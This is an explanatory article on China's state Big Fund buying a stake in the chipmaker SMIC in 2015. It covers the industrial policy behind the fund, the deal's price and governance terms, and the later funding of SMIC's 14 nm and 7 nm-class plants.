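# The Big Fund's 2015 investment in the chipmaker SMIC

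## Why did China's state chip fund want a stake in SMIC?

In February 2015 the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state investment company known as the Big Fund, agreed to buy 4.7 billion new shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), mainland China's largest contract chipmaker. Electronics360's *China Pumps Cash Into SMIC* (2015) reported that the fund would pay about HK$3.1 billion (US$400 million) for roughly 11.6% of the company, counting the new shares.

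SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. Most of its customers are "fabless" firms, which design and sell chips but own no factories. The foundry pays for the factories instead, and has to keep finding money to stay up to date.

Foundries market each generation of chipmaking technology as a process node, such as 65 nm, 28 nm or 14 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors into the same area. The number is only a label, not the measured length of any part of the chip.

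Each new node costs more than the one before. Finer patterns need more precise machines, which few manufacturers can supply, and more processing steps for every wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory builds its chips. At around 20 nm, the printing tools of the time could not print the densest layers in one exposure, so factories had to use two or more for each of those layers. A foundry must keep these machines busy because their depreciation is the same whether or not they run. It must also keep moving to newer nodes. SMIC warned in its *Form 20-F* for 2014, its annual report to US investors, that wafer prices fall as a process matures and that customers go elsewhere if a foundry does not upgrade. In *Semiconductors in China*, a paper for the consultancy McKinsey, Orr and Thomas (2014) thought that going to 20 nm and below was becoming too expensive for all but a small set of companies.

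### SMIC before the deal

SMIC, founded in 2000, is a Cayman Islands company with its head office in Shanghai. In 2014 its shares traded in Hong Kong and New York. Its revenue that year was US$1,970 million, down about 5% from 2013. It spent US$1,014 million, or about half of revenue, on factories and equipment (capital expenditure). This spending had doubled in two years, while revenue had grown by only 16%. The company planned to spend another US$1.4 billion on its foundry business in 2015, and it told investors that cash from operations might not cover this.

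SMIC was at least making money again. Three days before it announced the deal, SMIC (2015) reported its eleventh profitable quarter in a row. But its 2014 profit of US$126 million was only an eighth of that year's capital expenditure. SMIC had more cash to spend than its profit, because depreciation uses up no cash, but evidently not enough. It also still carried US$1,541 million of accumulated losses.

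SMIC's factories mostly made older chips. In 2014, 44% of its wafer sales came from the 0.18-micron (180 nm) node, 24% from 65 nm and 11% from 45 nm, the newest node with reported sales. The sales breakdown did not list 28 nm. In February 2015, management was still reporting progress in 28 nm development and said it was about to bring capacity online in Shanghai and Beijing.

SMIC was trying to catch up with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), for which 28 nm was already a mainstay. A Chinese news report from the summer of 2014, Laoyaoba's *中芯国际追赶行业领先技术* ("SMIC chases the industry's leading technology"), put SMIC about two years behind. Orr and Thomas wrote that mainland foundries usually lagged by three or four years because of cost, scale and, in some cases, export controls. The longer estimate seems more accurate, since SMIC had yet to report a 28 nm sale. However, in July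 2014 Qualcomm, a prominent US chip designer, had agreed to have SMIC make 28 nm smartphone chips starting in 2015.

SMIC had some protection from Taiwanese competition in China. The Taiwanese chipmakers TSMC and UMC both had factories on the mainland, but SMIC understood that Taiwan's government restricted the use of certain more advanced processes there. SMIC warned investors that Taiwan could lift those limits at any time.

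The Chinese state was already a large shareholder in SMIC when the Big Fund invested. Datang, a state-owned telecoms group, had bought in under an agreement of November 2008 and held 18.95% at the end of 2014. Country Hill, a subsidiary of the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation, followed in April 2011 and held 10.81%. Each had a pre-emptive right, which let it buy part of any new share issue to keep its percentage. Both used these rights in 2014 to buy bonds convertible into shares, and SMIC spent the proceeds of the first of these issues on factories for 12-inch wafers. Public money was also going into individual plants. Orr and Thomas noted that the backers of a new US$1.2 billion 12-inch wafer factory in Beijing included the city government.

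### The guidelines of June 2014

On 24 June 2014, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the policy behind the fund, a national guideline for the integrated circuit industry. Xinhua's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014) described two main instruments, a "leading group" of senior officials to coordinate policy and a special investment fund.

The *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要* (Outline for Promoting the Development of the National Integrated Circuit Industry), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released in full, begins by listing the industry's outstanding problems. It puts chipmakers' difficulty in raising finance first, ahead of weak innovation and poor coordination between the stages of production. It adds that China relied heavily on imported chips, and that the industry could therefore do little to support the country's competitiveness or its information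 security.

The targets for 2015 were industry sales above 350 billion yuan and "large-scale mass production" at 32/28 nm, as translated in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025). By 2020, sales were to be growing by more than 20% a year, with 16/14 nm also in mass production. By 2030, the main parts of the industry were to reach an advanced international level, with a number of Chinese companies in the world's top tier.

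The 2015 sales target required the industry to grow by about 40% in two years, from 250.8 billion yuan in 2013. Even that baseline was open to question. In *China Semi's goals and issues*, a research note for the broker Nomura, Aaron Jeng thought the industry association's statistics were probably too high. The drafters set the manufacturing targets for the whole country and named no company. But SMIC was the mainland's most advanced foundry, and it ended 2014 with no 28 nm sales and one year left to meet the targets.

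The 2014 Guidelines to Promote National Integrated Circuit Industry Development called for breaking the "investment and financing bottleneck" (投融资瓶颈) in chip manufacturing, expanding 45/40 nm capacity, and building 32/28 nm lines as soon as possible, followed by lines at 22/20 nm and 16/14 nm. The fund was to raise money from large companies, financial institutions and other investors, and to run on market principles. It was to invest mainly in chip manufacturing, with some money for design, packaging, equipment and materials. It was also supposed to improve the governance of the companies it backed and leave them able to grow on their own.

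### Why an equity fund?

The State Council's 2014 chip industry guidelines give little explanation for buying shares rather than giving grants, beyond stating that the market should play the decisive role in allocating resources. In addition to the fund, they promise older kinds of help, namely tax relief, duty-free imports of equipment, loans from state banks and a preference for secure domestic products in government purchasing.

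Outside observers attributed the change to past failures. Allen Lu, who headed the China office of SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, recalled in *Challenges and Opportunities for China in the Semiconductor Industry* that the government had directly built two production lines in the 1990s, under programmes numbered 908 and 909. Orr and Thomas judged that earlier programmes had favoured research and academia over business and had spread the money too thinly. At one point the government had investments in 130 fabrication sites across more than 15 provinces, and none reached a useful scale. Under the new approach, professional managers would pick investments for profit while staying within the government's policy aims. In a study for the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, Dieter Ernst called this a "hybrid model".

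Selling shares also suited the finances of a company like SMIC. New equity carries no interest and no repayment date, so it does not use up cash while a factory is still working up to full capacity. It also makes further borrowing easier by giving lenders a larger cushion against losses. SMIC's existing loans already required it to maintain certain financial ratios and limited its ability to pay dividends or sell assets. Unlike a grant, shares give the state a portion of any later gain, a vote, and in this case the right to nominate a director. The investment may still have included a subsidy, since a government can subsidise a company by paying too much for its shares or by accepting a lower return than a private investor would.

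### The Big Fund

The fund was set up in September 2014, and MIIT announced it on 14 October. Xinhua's *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry* (2014) named founders including China Development Bank Capital (the investment arm of a state policy bank), China Tobacco, China Mobile and two local state investors, E-Town Capital of Beijing and Guosheng Group of Shanghai. The Ministry of Finance became the largest shareholder, with more than a third. China Development Bank Capital took more than a fifth, and China Tobacco, a state-owned cigarette monopoly with cash to invest, took about a ninth.

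MIIT gave no figure for the fund's size. Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, had reported a plan for 120 billion yuan (US$19.3 billion) that July. The first phase eventually raised 139 billion yuan (about US$21 billion), according to *China Industrial Policy for Semiconductors* (Garcia Herrero, 2022). The US$400 million SMIC purchase used about 2% of that.

A separate company, Sino IC Capital, managed the fund's money. China Development Bank had set it up in August 2014 and was to own 45% of it. The fund's board set strategy and approved large projects, and Sino IC Capital carried them out. Even if its managers were professionals, Sino IC Capital was not an independent investment firm, because the largest investors above it were a ministry and a state bank.

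The fund put most of its early money into manufacturing, at least 60% according to the Chinese brokerage GF Securities' estimate. SEMI China later named SMIC and the Hua Hong group, another Shanghai foundry business, as the fund's main manufacturing investments, and said one aim was to expand 32/28 nm capacity faster.

### The case for SMIC, and the doubts

Neither side said much in public about why the fund chose SMIC. SMIC (2015) announced that it would use the money for capital expenditure, debt repayment and general corporate purposes. Its chief executive, Tzu-Yin Chiu, saw the investment as recognition of "SMIC's important role in the China semiconductor ecosystem" and hoped for a stronger foothold in China. MIIT had described only the fund's general aims of investing in chipmaking and promoting mergers. Any fuller account of the motive is an inference from the guidelines and SMIC's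 position, though a fairly safe one. The fund had instructions to put manufacturing first, the national deadline for 28 nm fell that same year, and there were few alternatives to SMIC.

The fund and SMIC were also already partners. In December 2014 the fund had agreed to join a SMIC subsidiary and the Chinese packaging company JCET in investing in a bid for STATS ChipPAC, a Singaporean packaging and testing firm.

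Analysts most often pointed to China's dependence on imported chips. Orr and Thomas estimated that imports met more than 90% of the country's chip consumption. Ernst, in another study for the East-West Center, put the share at 80% or more and noted that the trade deficit in chips had overtaken spending on imported crude oil. Many of those chips left China again inside exported phones and computers, so the figures reflect the needs of its electronics factories as much as those of its consumers. The security argument does not depend on the exact share. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy (2019)*, an article in a journal of the US International Trade Commission, said the Chinese government believed that reliance on foreign production was a serious national security weakness. The guidelines express the same concern in milder words.

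The size of global competitors was a reason to concentrate the money in a few companies. Lu calculated that five companies accounted for 66% of the chip industry's spending worldwide. A dozen modest Chinese foundries would have had little chance against them. Orr and Thomas expected the government to build up a few national champions, and gave SMIC as their example in manufacturing. Jeng thought resources should go to the market leaders.

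China's chip designers also needed factories to make their chips. HiSilicon, owned by the telecoms company Huawei, and Spreadtrum, which designed phone chips, were growing fast. SMIC's accounts reflect such demand. Its sales to customers from mainland China and Hong Kong rose from US$578 million in 2012 to US$852 million in 2014, while sales to US customers fell by US$85 million. But SMIC had no working 28 nm process, so it could not make the designers' most advanced chips, and that business went abroad.

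But Orr and Thomas wrote that the government had already tried several times to build a chip industry and that none of the attempts "really took hold". SMIC's accumulated losses seem to support this, though they understate how well the newer state shareholders had done. SMIC earned its owners about US$100 million in total from 2011 to 2014, so the losses date from its first decade. Datang bought preferred shares in 2011 at a price equivalent to HK$0.539 per ordinary share, and the Big Fund's price of HK$0.6593 was 22% higher, a gain of roughly 6% a year. That is a low return for the risk of owning a foundry.

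In August 2015, Lu worried that relying too much on government could make the companies that received the money less competitive and distract them from sustained research. Ernst welcomed the use of fund managers but found that the strategy still had limited flexibility.

A commercial objection to pursuing 14 nm also follows from what Orr and Thomas observed about cost. If fewer and fewer designs were going to move to 20 nm and below, a foundry with cheap, older technology would soon be able to serve more of the world market. SMIC's 2015 plans partly fitted that view. The main items were the Beijing factory, intended for 28 nm, and a Shenzhen plant for older processes on 8-inch wafers. An investor who cared only about profit might have told SMIC to fill those factories and let others pay for 14 nm, but the Big Fund's sponsors had already set 2020 as the date for 14 nm production.

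## What did the fund buy in 2015, at what price and with what rights?

In June 2015 the Big Fund bought 4.7 billion new shares from SMIC. In December it bought 2.7 billion existing shares from Country Hill, the sovereign wealth fund's subsidiary, so SMIC received no money from that purchase.

### The price

The fund and SMIC signed the *Share Purchase Agreement* (2015) for the first purchase on 12 February, after the Hong Kong market had closed. The fund agreed to pay HK$0.6593 a share, or HK$3,098.71 million in total. SMIC (2015) announced that the price was 7.14% below that day's close of HK$0.71 and 5.41% below the average close of the last ten trading days.

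The new shares equalled 13.10% of SMIC's existing share capital and gave the fund 11.58% of the enlarged total once SMIC had issued them. An investor who owned 10% of SMIC before the issue and bought no more shares would have owned about 8.8% afterwards. SMIC expected to raise HK$3,094.71 million after costs, a little over a quarter of its planned spending on the foundry business in 2015.

SMIC's shares rose between signing and closing. On 1 June, a week before the deal closed, they were at HK$0.89, according to closing prices SMIC later published, so the fund's price was 26% below the market price. Investors may have bid up the shares partly because of the deal, so the February discount is a fairer measure of what SMIC gave up.

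### Approvals and closing

SMIC's shareholders did not vote on the sale because they had already given the directors a general mandate, which is advance permission to issue shares, at their annual meeting in June 2014. The mandate covered up to 20% of the share capital, or almost 7 billion shares, and the fund's purchase used about two-thirds of them. The fund did not become a "connected person" under Hong Kong's listing rules until June 2015. SMIC explained that Datang and Country Hill were already connected persons because they were substantial shareholders, so it could not sell them new shares without the approval of its independent shareholders.

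Under the fund's contract with SMIC, the deal could not take effect until the fund had shown that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, approved of it. Before closing, the fund also had to obtain any clearances it needed from the State Administration of Foreign Exchange and the Ministry of Commerce. The Hong Kong stock exchange had to agree to list the new shares.

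The parties had four months to complete the deal, after which either could normally withdraw. They completed it on 8 June, four days before the deadline. SMIC issued the shares to Xinxin (Hongkong) Capital, the fund's wholly owned subsidiary, which has held them since.

The fund had some influence over SMIC even before it owned any shares, through obligations that ended at closing. SMIC could not negotiate with other investors about new equity, and it needed the fund's agreement to start building any plant it had not already disclosed. It also had to discuss important operational matters with the fund on request and consider any reasonable suggestions.

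### The fund's rights and obligations

The fund gained the right to nominate one member of SMIC's board for as long as it held at least 5% of the shares. To be appointed, the nominee had to pass SMIC's usual background and conflict checks, and the existing board had to judge that the appointment was in the interest of the company and its shareholders as a whole.

The fund also received a pre-emptive right, again only while it held at least 5%. If SMIC proposed to issue new shares or convertible bonds, the fund had ten business days to claim its portion, on the same terms as the other buyers. Exceptions included employee share schemes, shares issued to pay for acquisitions and the conversion of SMIC's existing bonds. The fund's stake could therefore shrink even if it sold no shares, and by April 2017 it had fallen to 15.9%. China IC Fund's *Schedule 13D*, an ownership report to the US securities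 regulator, attributes the fall to share options and converted bonds.

In return, the fund agreed not to sell the new shares without SMIC's consent for two years after closing, until June 2017. It could still move them to a subsidiary or to another fund under its management. This lock-up did not cover shares that the fund bought from anyone other than SMIC.

The fund also promised never to sell the new shares to a competitor. The contract with SMIC defines competitors as the ten largest foundries or semiconductor companies in the world by revenue, and the ten largest chip manufacturers in mainland China, at the time of closing. The only exception was for genuine open-market sales in which the fund could not tell who was buying, and these were limited to 1% of SMIC's share capital in any 30 days. At that rate, selling all 4.7 billion shares would have taken about eleven months. The ban probably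 ruled out a direct sale to Hua Hong, the fund's other main manufacturing investment, although promoting mergers was one of the fund's general aims.

A more unusual term barred the fund from doing anything that would take the combined holding of mainland Chinese shareholders above 48%. This total included every shareholder whose ultimate controlling owner was a citizen or company of mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The term covered only the fund's own actions, so the fund did not have to sell shares if other mainland investors bought enough to pass 48%.

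The parties wrote that the cap was "aimed to support the company's growth of business" but did not explain how. SMIC probably wanted to be able to tell foreign customers, equipment suppliers and export-licensing officials that mainland investors did not own most of the company. At the end of 2015 the Big Fund, Datang and Country Hill together held about 37%, well below the cap, though this figure excludes any smaller mainland shareholders.

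### No technology target

The contract required SMIC to spend the money on the uses it had announced. This was a weak constraint, because one of those uses, "general corporate purposes", covers almost any ordinary expense.

The covenants contain no technology target. SMIC did not promise to reach 28 nm or 14 nm by any date, to build a particular factory or to buy Chinese equipment, and the fund had no right to reclaim its money if SMIC fell behind. Process nodes appear only in an intellectual property warranty, in which SMIC stated that, as far as it knew, it held the rights it needed for a list of its processes.

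The parties probably made no unpublished promise before signing, because they agreed that the contract, its related transaction documents and a separate confidentiality agreement made up their entire understanding. They could still have reached other agreements later, and SMIC's managers would have known about the national targets for 28 nm and 14 nm without a contract. But if the fund wanted faster progress, it would have had to press for it through its director, its votes and its ability to offer more money.

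### How far Datang and Country Hill joined in

The new issue entitled Datang and Country Hill to buy shares at the fund's price, and both told SMIC on 2 March 2015 that they would. SMIC had calculated that Datang could invest up to HK$864.94 million and Country Hill up to HK$477.42 million. Datang eventually spent HK$634.15 million, or 73% of its maximum, and Country Hill spent HK$213.30 million, or 45%. Independent shareholders approved both purchases in August.

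Datang also sold 602 million SMIC shares on the open market between May and October 2015 for about HK$460 million, and bought 80 million for HK$57 million, according to its *Schedule 13D/A*. Its net new investment in SMIC shares was therefore only about HK$231 million, and it sold some convertible bonds as well. Country Hill had sold 906 million shares between December 2014 and May 2015, according to China Investment Corporation's *Schedule 13D*. The two older state shareholders took part in the fundraising, but neither matched the Big Fund's commitment.

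Together, the three state investors paid SMIC HK$3.95 billion (about US$509 million) for new shares in 2015.

| Buyer | Seller | Shares (millions) | Price per share (HK$) | Total (HK$ millions) | Completed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund | SMIC | 4,700.0 | 0.6593 | 3,098.7 | 8 June |
| Country Hill | SMIC | 323.5 | 0.6593 | 213.3 | 25 September |
| Datang | SMIC | 961.8 | 0.6593 | 634.1 | 9 October |
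| Big Fund | Country Hill | 2,700.0 | 0.7500 | 2,025.0 | 28 December |

### The purchase from Country Hill

On 14 October 2015, less than three weeks after receiving its new shares, Country Hill agreed to sell 2.7 billion shares to the Big Fund at HK$0.75 each. The price was 14% more than the fund had paid SMIC, but in line with the market, since the shares closed between HK$0.71 and HK$0.76 that month. The sale closed on 28 December.

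The HK$2,025 million (about US$260 million) went to China Investment Corporation, through Country Hill, and none of it went to SMIC. One state investor was buying most of another's holding. Country Hill had acquired most of its shares in 2011 at the equivalent of HK$0.539 each and made about 39% on those. Altogether the Big Fund spent HK$5,124 million on SMIC shares in 2015, but only about 60% of that reached the company, so counting the whole sum as support for SMIC overstates the support by about HK$2 billion.

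Neither side gave a specific reason for the sale. China IC Fund said in its filing that it might buy, hold, vote or sell shares to benefit from changes in SMIC's share price, operations or strategy. Datang's filing used almost identical wording, so this is standard legal language and poor evidence of a motive. The sale gave the Big Fund more votes but did not bring SMIC any closer to the 48% limit, because the shares passed from one mainland investor to another.

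The fund now held 7.4 billion of SMIC's 42.07 billion shares, or 17.6%. The fund's own filing gives 17.7%, apparently because it used a slightly lower share count. SMIC listed Datang as the largest shareholder with 18.3%, only 300 million shares more than the fund. Country Hill kept about 1.4%, plus bonds it could convert into more shares.

### Did the fund control SMIC?

SMIC said in its 2015 annual report that it did not believe any company, foreign government or other person owned or controlled it, alone or jointly. This seems right for the Big Fund alone, because a holder of 17.6% cannot elect directors without other shareholders' support, and Datang had more votes.

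The Big Fund and Datang together are harder to judge. They held 35.9% of the shares, enough for a majority at any meeting where less than about 72% of the shares were voted. The Big Fund declared that it had no arrangement with anyone about how to vote. Both investors also had a reason to stay formally separate, because Hong Kong's takeover code normally requires investors who act together and pass 30% of the votes to make an offer for the whole company. But Datang belonged to the state, and the Ministry of Finance was the Big Fund's largest shareholder, so the two could have followed the same policy without an agreement.

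The board's membership gives a better idea of the state's influence. In March 2016, six of SMIC's eleven directors came from the government or state-owned companies. Ren Kai and Lu Jun were senior executives of the fund's manager, Sino IC Capital, and Datang had nominated Gao Yonggang and Chen Shanzhi. Zhou Jie ran an investment group owned by the Shanghai city government. The chairman, Zhou Zixue, had come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). This suggests that SMIC's statement about control describes the formal position more than the state's actual influence, though it does not prove that the six voted together or on instructions.

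Zhou Zixue became chairman on 6 March 2015, three weeks after SMIC signed the contract with the fund. He replaced Zhang Wenyi, who resigned that day. Zhou had been MIIT's chief economist since 2009. The contract gave the fund no say over the chairmanship, and in March the fund did not yet own any shares. Zhou's appointment is therefore better evidence that the state could influence SMIC without the fund than that the fund's investment secured him the post.

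The fund's directors, Ren and Lu, could vote on SMIC's budget, strategy and choice of executives, but they could not approve its deals with their employer. Ren abstained in August 2015 when the board approved an equipment-leasing joint venture with the fund, Sino IC Leasing. In December he did not vote on a US$280 million share issue by a SMIC subsidiary, SJ Semiconductor, to which SMIC was contributing US$160 million and the fund US$100 million. In March 2016 SMIC declared that both Ren and Lu had a material interest in an agreement under which Sino IC Leasing could charge SMIC up to US$1.5 billion a year for leasing and other financial services.

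### The second board seat

The contract entitled the fund to nominate one director, and it nominated Ren. He joined the board on 11 August 2015, although SMIC was supposed to have the fund's nominee in place by the closing in June. Lu joined the board on 18 February 2016, seven weeks after the fund completed its purchase from Country Hill. Lu also joined the committee that recommends new directors and plans the succession of the chairman and chief executive (SMIC, *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Members of Nomination Committee*, 2016).

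Lu's seat had no apparent basis in any contract. In its 2015 annual report, SMIC said that Datang had a contractual right to nominate two directors and the Big Fund one, and that no other shareholder had such a right. It described Ren as the fund's nominee but said the board had appointed Lu. The purchase from Country Hill could not have created a right to a second seat, since SMIC was not a party to it. The most likely explanation is that the board chose to treat SMIC's two largest shareholders alike once their holdings were almost equal, though SMIC never gave this reason. Lu still had to stand for election by shareholders at the next annual meeting.

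Ren and Lu were both still directors in February 2020, according to a board list from SMIC (2020). By January 2026, after later share issues and sales, the fund owned only 4.50% of SMIC, too little to nominate even one director under the 2015 contract. Yet two of the nine directors, Yang Lumin and Huang Dengshan, were its nominees, according to SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*. Huang was also a vice president of the fund. Both nominees abstained when the board voted to buy the fund's stake in SMNC, SMIC's Beijing joint venture, in exchange for new SMIC shares.

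The 5% threshold may explain one of these seats. Under the contract, the fund cannot nominate a director while it owns less than 5%, but a sitting director does not have to leave, and the fund may have nominated both men when it owned more. The contract would not have entitled it to two seats at any level of ownership. In 2016 the fund had 17.6% of the shares and 18% of the board seats. By January 2026 its stake had fallen to 4.5%, but it had 22% of the seats. Its board seats evidently depended more on its standing as the national chip fund than on its votes or its contract.

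The share exchange then took the fund back above the threshold, and SMIC expected it to hold 8.39% afterwards. *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reported the fund's new rank in June. Yang and Huang were still on the board in August, when SMIC published its interim results, *2026年中期業績公告* (2026).

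## How far did the fund's money carry SMIC to 14 nm and smaller chips?

SMIC received roughly US$400 million from the Big Fund in June 2015, about a quarter of its US$1,573 million capital expenditure that year. The payment was enough to cover most of the US$559 million increase in capital expenditure since 2014. But SMIC reported that its newest technology, 28 nm, made up only 0.13% of its 2015 wafer sales, or less than US$3 million. The national guidelines had set 2015 as the year for large-scale production at 28 nm.

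No one can trace the fund's money to a particular node, because SMIC could use it for general purposes and paid for its factories from a pool that also held cash from operations, bank loans and the proceeds of other share and bond sales. SMIC could, for example, have used the fund's money to repay a loan for its Shenzhen plant and then spent its own cash on 14 nm research, and its accounts would not show the connection.

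SMIC's factories ran at 100.7% of rated capacity in 2015, so it had good commercial reasons to expand its older lines even without the fund's money. Newer nodes, which had hardly any sales, would have been easier to postpone. The money may therefore have helped 28 nm and 14 nm more than the sales figures suggest, but the size of that effect is guesswork.

### The later and larger sums

The fund's bigger investments went into individual plants, starting with SMNC, SMIC's joint venture in Beijing. SMIC had founded SMNC in 2013, before the fund existed, with two companies owned by the city government. The South China Morning Post reported that the two companies would invest US$540 million for 45%. SMNC began mass production in the last quarter of 2015 and could make 6,000 12-inch wafers a month by the end of the year. Its goal was 35,000. The Big Fund invested US$636 million in 2016 and agreed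 in 2017 to add US$900 million, which took its share to 32%. Little of this money can have helped with 14 nm, since SMNC mainly makes chips at 28 to 65 nm, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce.

SMIC founded SMSC, its Shanghai plant for 14 nm chips, in December 2016. A year later, SMSC owned little except cash and balances with other SMIC companies. In January 2018 SMIC, the Big Fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to raise SMSC's capital from US$210 million to US$3.5 billion. SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transactions in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2018) set the Big Fund's contribution at US$946.5 million and the Shanghai fund's at US$800 million. SMIC would provide the remaining US$1,753.5 million, including what it had already paid in. Caixin Global's *Government Cash Fires Up Chinese Chipmaker’s New Plant* (2018) put the project's expected cost at about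 US$10.2 billion, but the partners were bound to contribute only the first US$3.5 billion.

The Big Fund would pay its share only after the Shanghai authorities approved a subsidy to SMSC worth at least 4% of the fund's contribution every year for at least five years. That comes to at least US$38 million a year, or US$189 million over five years, on top of the equity.

By May 2020 all three investors had paid in full, and they agreed to raise SMSC's capital again, to US$6.5 billion. Half of the new money came from Phase II, the Big Fund's successor, which the state had set up in 2019. SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020) put Phase II's contribution at US$1.5 billion. SMIC and a second Shanghai fund added US$750 million each.

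The Big Fund also bought more of SMIC itself. In December 2017 SMIC sold 241 million new shares to outside investors at HK$10.65 each, along with US$65 million of securities convertible into shares. The sale triggered the fund's pre-emptive right under the 2015 contract. In April 2018, according to SMIC's *Form 6-K* (2018), the fund agreed to buy about 57 million shares at the same price, for roughly US$77 million, and US$300 million of the convertible securities. The share price was 62% higher than the fund had paid in 2015, after adjusting for SMIC's merger of every ten shares into one in December 2016. The fund needed far less than US$300 million of the convertible securities to keep its percentage, so most of that purchase was a new decision to invest.

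SMIC's largest fundraising was its Shanghai listing in July 2020, which raised about 53.2 billion yuan (US$7.6 billion), 19 times what the Big Fund paid in 2015. Phase II bought about 3.5 billion yuan of the shares, less than 7% of the total. SMM's *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment* (2020) reports that Phase II agreed that December to put US$1,224.5 million into a new Beijing venture. In *SMIC, Beijing to build $7.6 billion wafer fab*, Clarke quoted the venture's purpose as "28nm and above ICs" and found the wording unclear, but in the industry it normally means 28 nm and older.

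| Agreed | Investor | Recipient | Amount (US$ millions) | Investor's resulting share | SMIC's share of the venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Big Fund | SMNC | 636 | 26.5% | 51% |
| 2017 | Big Fund | SMNC | 900 | 32% | 51% |
| January 2018 | Big Fund | SMSC | 946.5 | 27.0% | 50.1% |
| April 2018 | Big Fund | SMIC | about 377 | about 15.8%, before any conversion | – |
| May 2020 | Phase II | SMSC | 1,500 | 23.1% (Big Fund falls to 14.6%) | 38.5% |
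| July 2020 | Phase II | SMIC (Shanghai listing) | about 500 | about 1.7% | – |
| December 2020 | Phase II | New Beijing venture | 1,224.5 | 24.5% | 51% |

By 2018, the Big Fund had committed about US$3.3 billion to SMIC and these two ventures, including the 2015 share issue. Nearly half went to SMNC and its older nodes, 29% went to SMSC, and the 2015 payment made up about 12%.

### How SMIC kept control of the plants

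After the 2020 round, SMIC owned 38.5% of SMSC, the two phases of the national fund together owned 37.6%, and the two Shanghai funds owned the rest. SMIC could still appoint four of the seven directors, nominate the chairman and run the plant from day to day. The partners kept a veto over some decisions, such as admitting new investors or changing the amount of capital.

Because SMIC controlled SMSC, it could include all of the plant's revenue and costs in its group accounts and then assign the partners their share of the profit or loss. If SMSC lost US$100 million in a year, SMIC's shareholders would bear about US$39 million and the state funds about US$61 million. Sharing losses this way matters most when a plant is new and has few orders.

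SMIC was already benefiting from such an arrangement in 2015. The group earned US$222 million that year, but SMIC's shareholders earned US$253 million because the outside owners of its subsidiaries bore a net loss of US$31 million. Most of that loss probably came from SMNC, which was just starting up. In exchange, SMIC gave up a similar share of any later profits.

### From 28 nm to 14 nm

SMIC had begun to organise its 14 nm work before the Big Fund owned any shares. On 23 June 2015, two weeks after the fund's purchase closed, SMIC announced a research company with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research institute imec. The four partners must have been negotiating for some time before that. SMIC held the majority of the company, and its first task was to work on 14 nm technology.

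SMIC started volume production at 14 nm in the last quarter of 2019, when 14 nm chips made up about 1% of its wafer sales. That met the guidelines' 2020 deadline, though on a small scale. In June 2020 SMIC reported that SMSC could make 6,000 14 nm wafers a month, about a sixth of its goal of 35,000. SMSC had used a little over US$1 billion by the end of 2019, so the 2018 funding round was more than enough to get production started.

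### Smaller than 14 nm

SMIC disclosed the figures for 28 nm and 14 nm. For later nodes, the best evidence comes from laboratories that cut chips open and measure them under electron microscopes. The Canadian firm TechInsights identified a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and described it in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. The main processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023, was made with an improved 7 nm-class process called N+2.

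N+3 is the newest SMIC process that outsiders have confirmed. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and judged it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC had published no roadmap mentioning a 5 nm or 6 nm process. Using the research firm SemiAnalysis's own measurements, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, calculated that N+3 has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a process several generations old.

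SMIC's N+3 process has a similar density to TSMC's N6, but Ahmad and Wagner judged it more complex and costly. Huawei's fastest processor core also used 4.5 watts to do less work than an Apple efficiency core did on one watt. Some of the efficiency gap comes from Huawei's design and from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder for outsiders to measure. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that put SMIC's yield of fully working 7 nm chips at 20%. Tom's Hardware repeated a similar figure from Bloomberg for the largest chips from Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Both figures rest on unnamed sources or second-hand reports, and neither applies to small phone processors, which fail less often.

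The size of the silicon pieces in Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is consistent with low yields. The research group Epoch AI noted that the chip uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, used two of about 665. A larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, a process that yields 20% at 665 square millimetres would yield about 38% at 400. The Ascend 950's real yield could be quite different because it uses N+3, but the calculation shows why Huawei might accept a smaller chip.

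Estimates of capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also for SemiAnalysis, projected that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month. Some of the gap may be the difference between what the installed machines could make and what they did make. Demand certainly exceeded supply by July 2026, when *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill.

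SMIC had achieved less by 2025 than sales of Huawei's AI chips suggest. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of Ascend silicon from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. It considered Huawei's main bottleneck to be high-bandwidth memory, which SMIC does not make.

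### Other explanations for SMIC's progress

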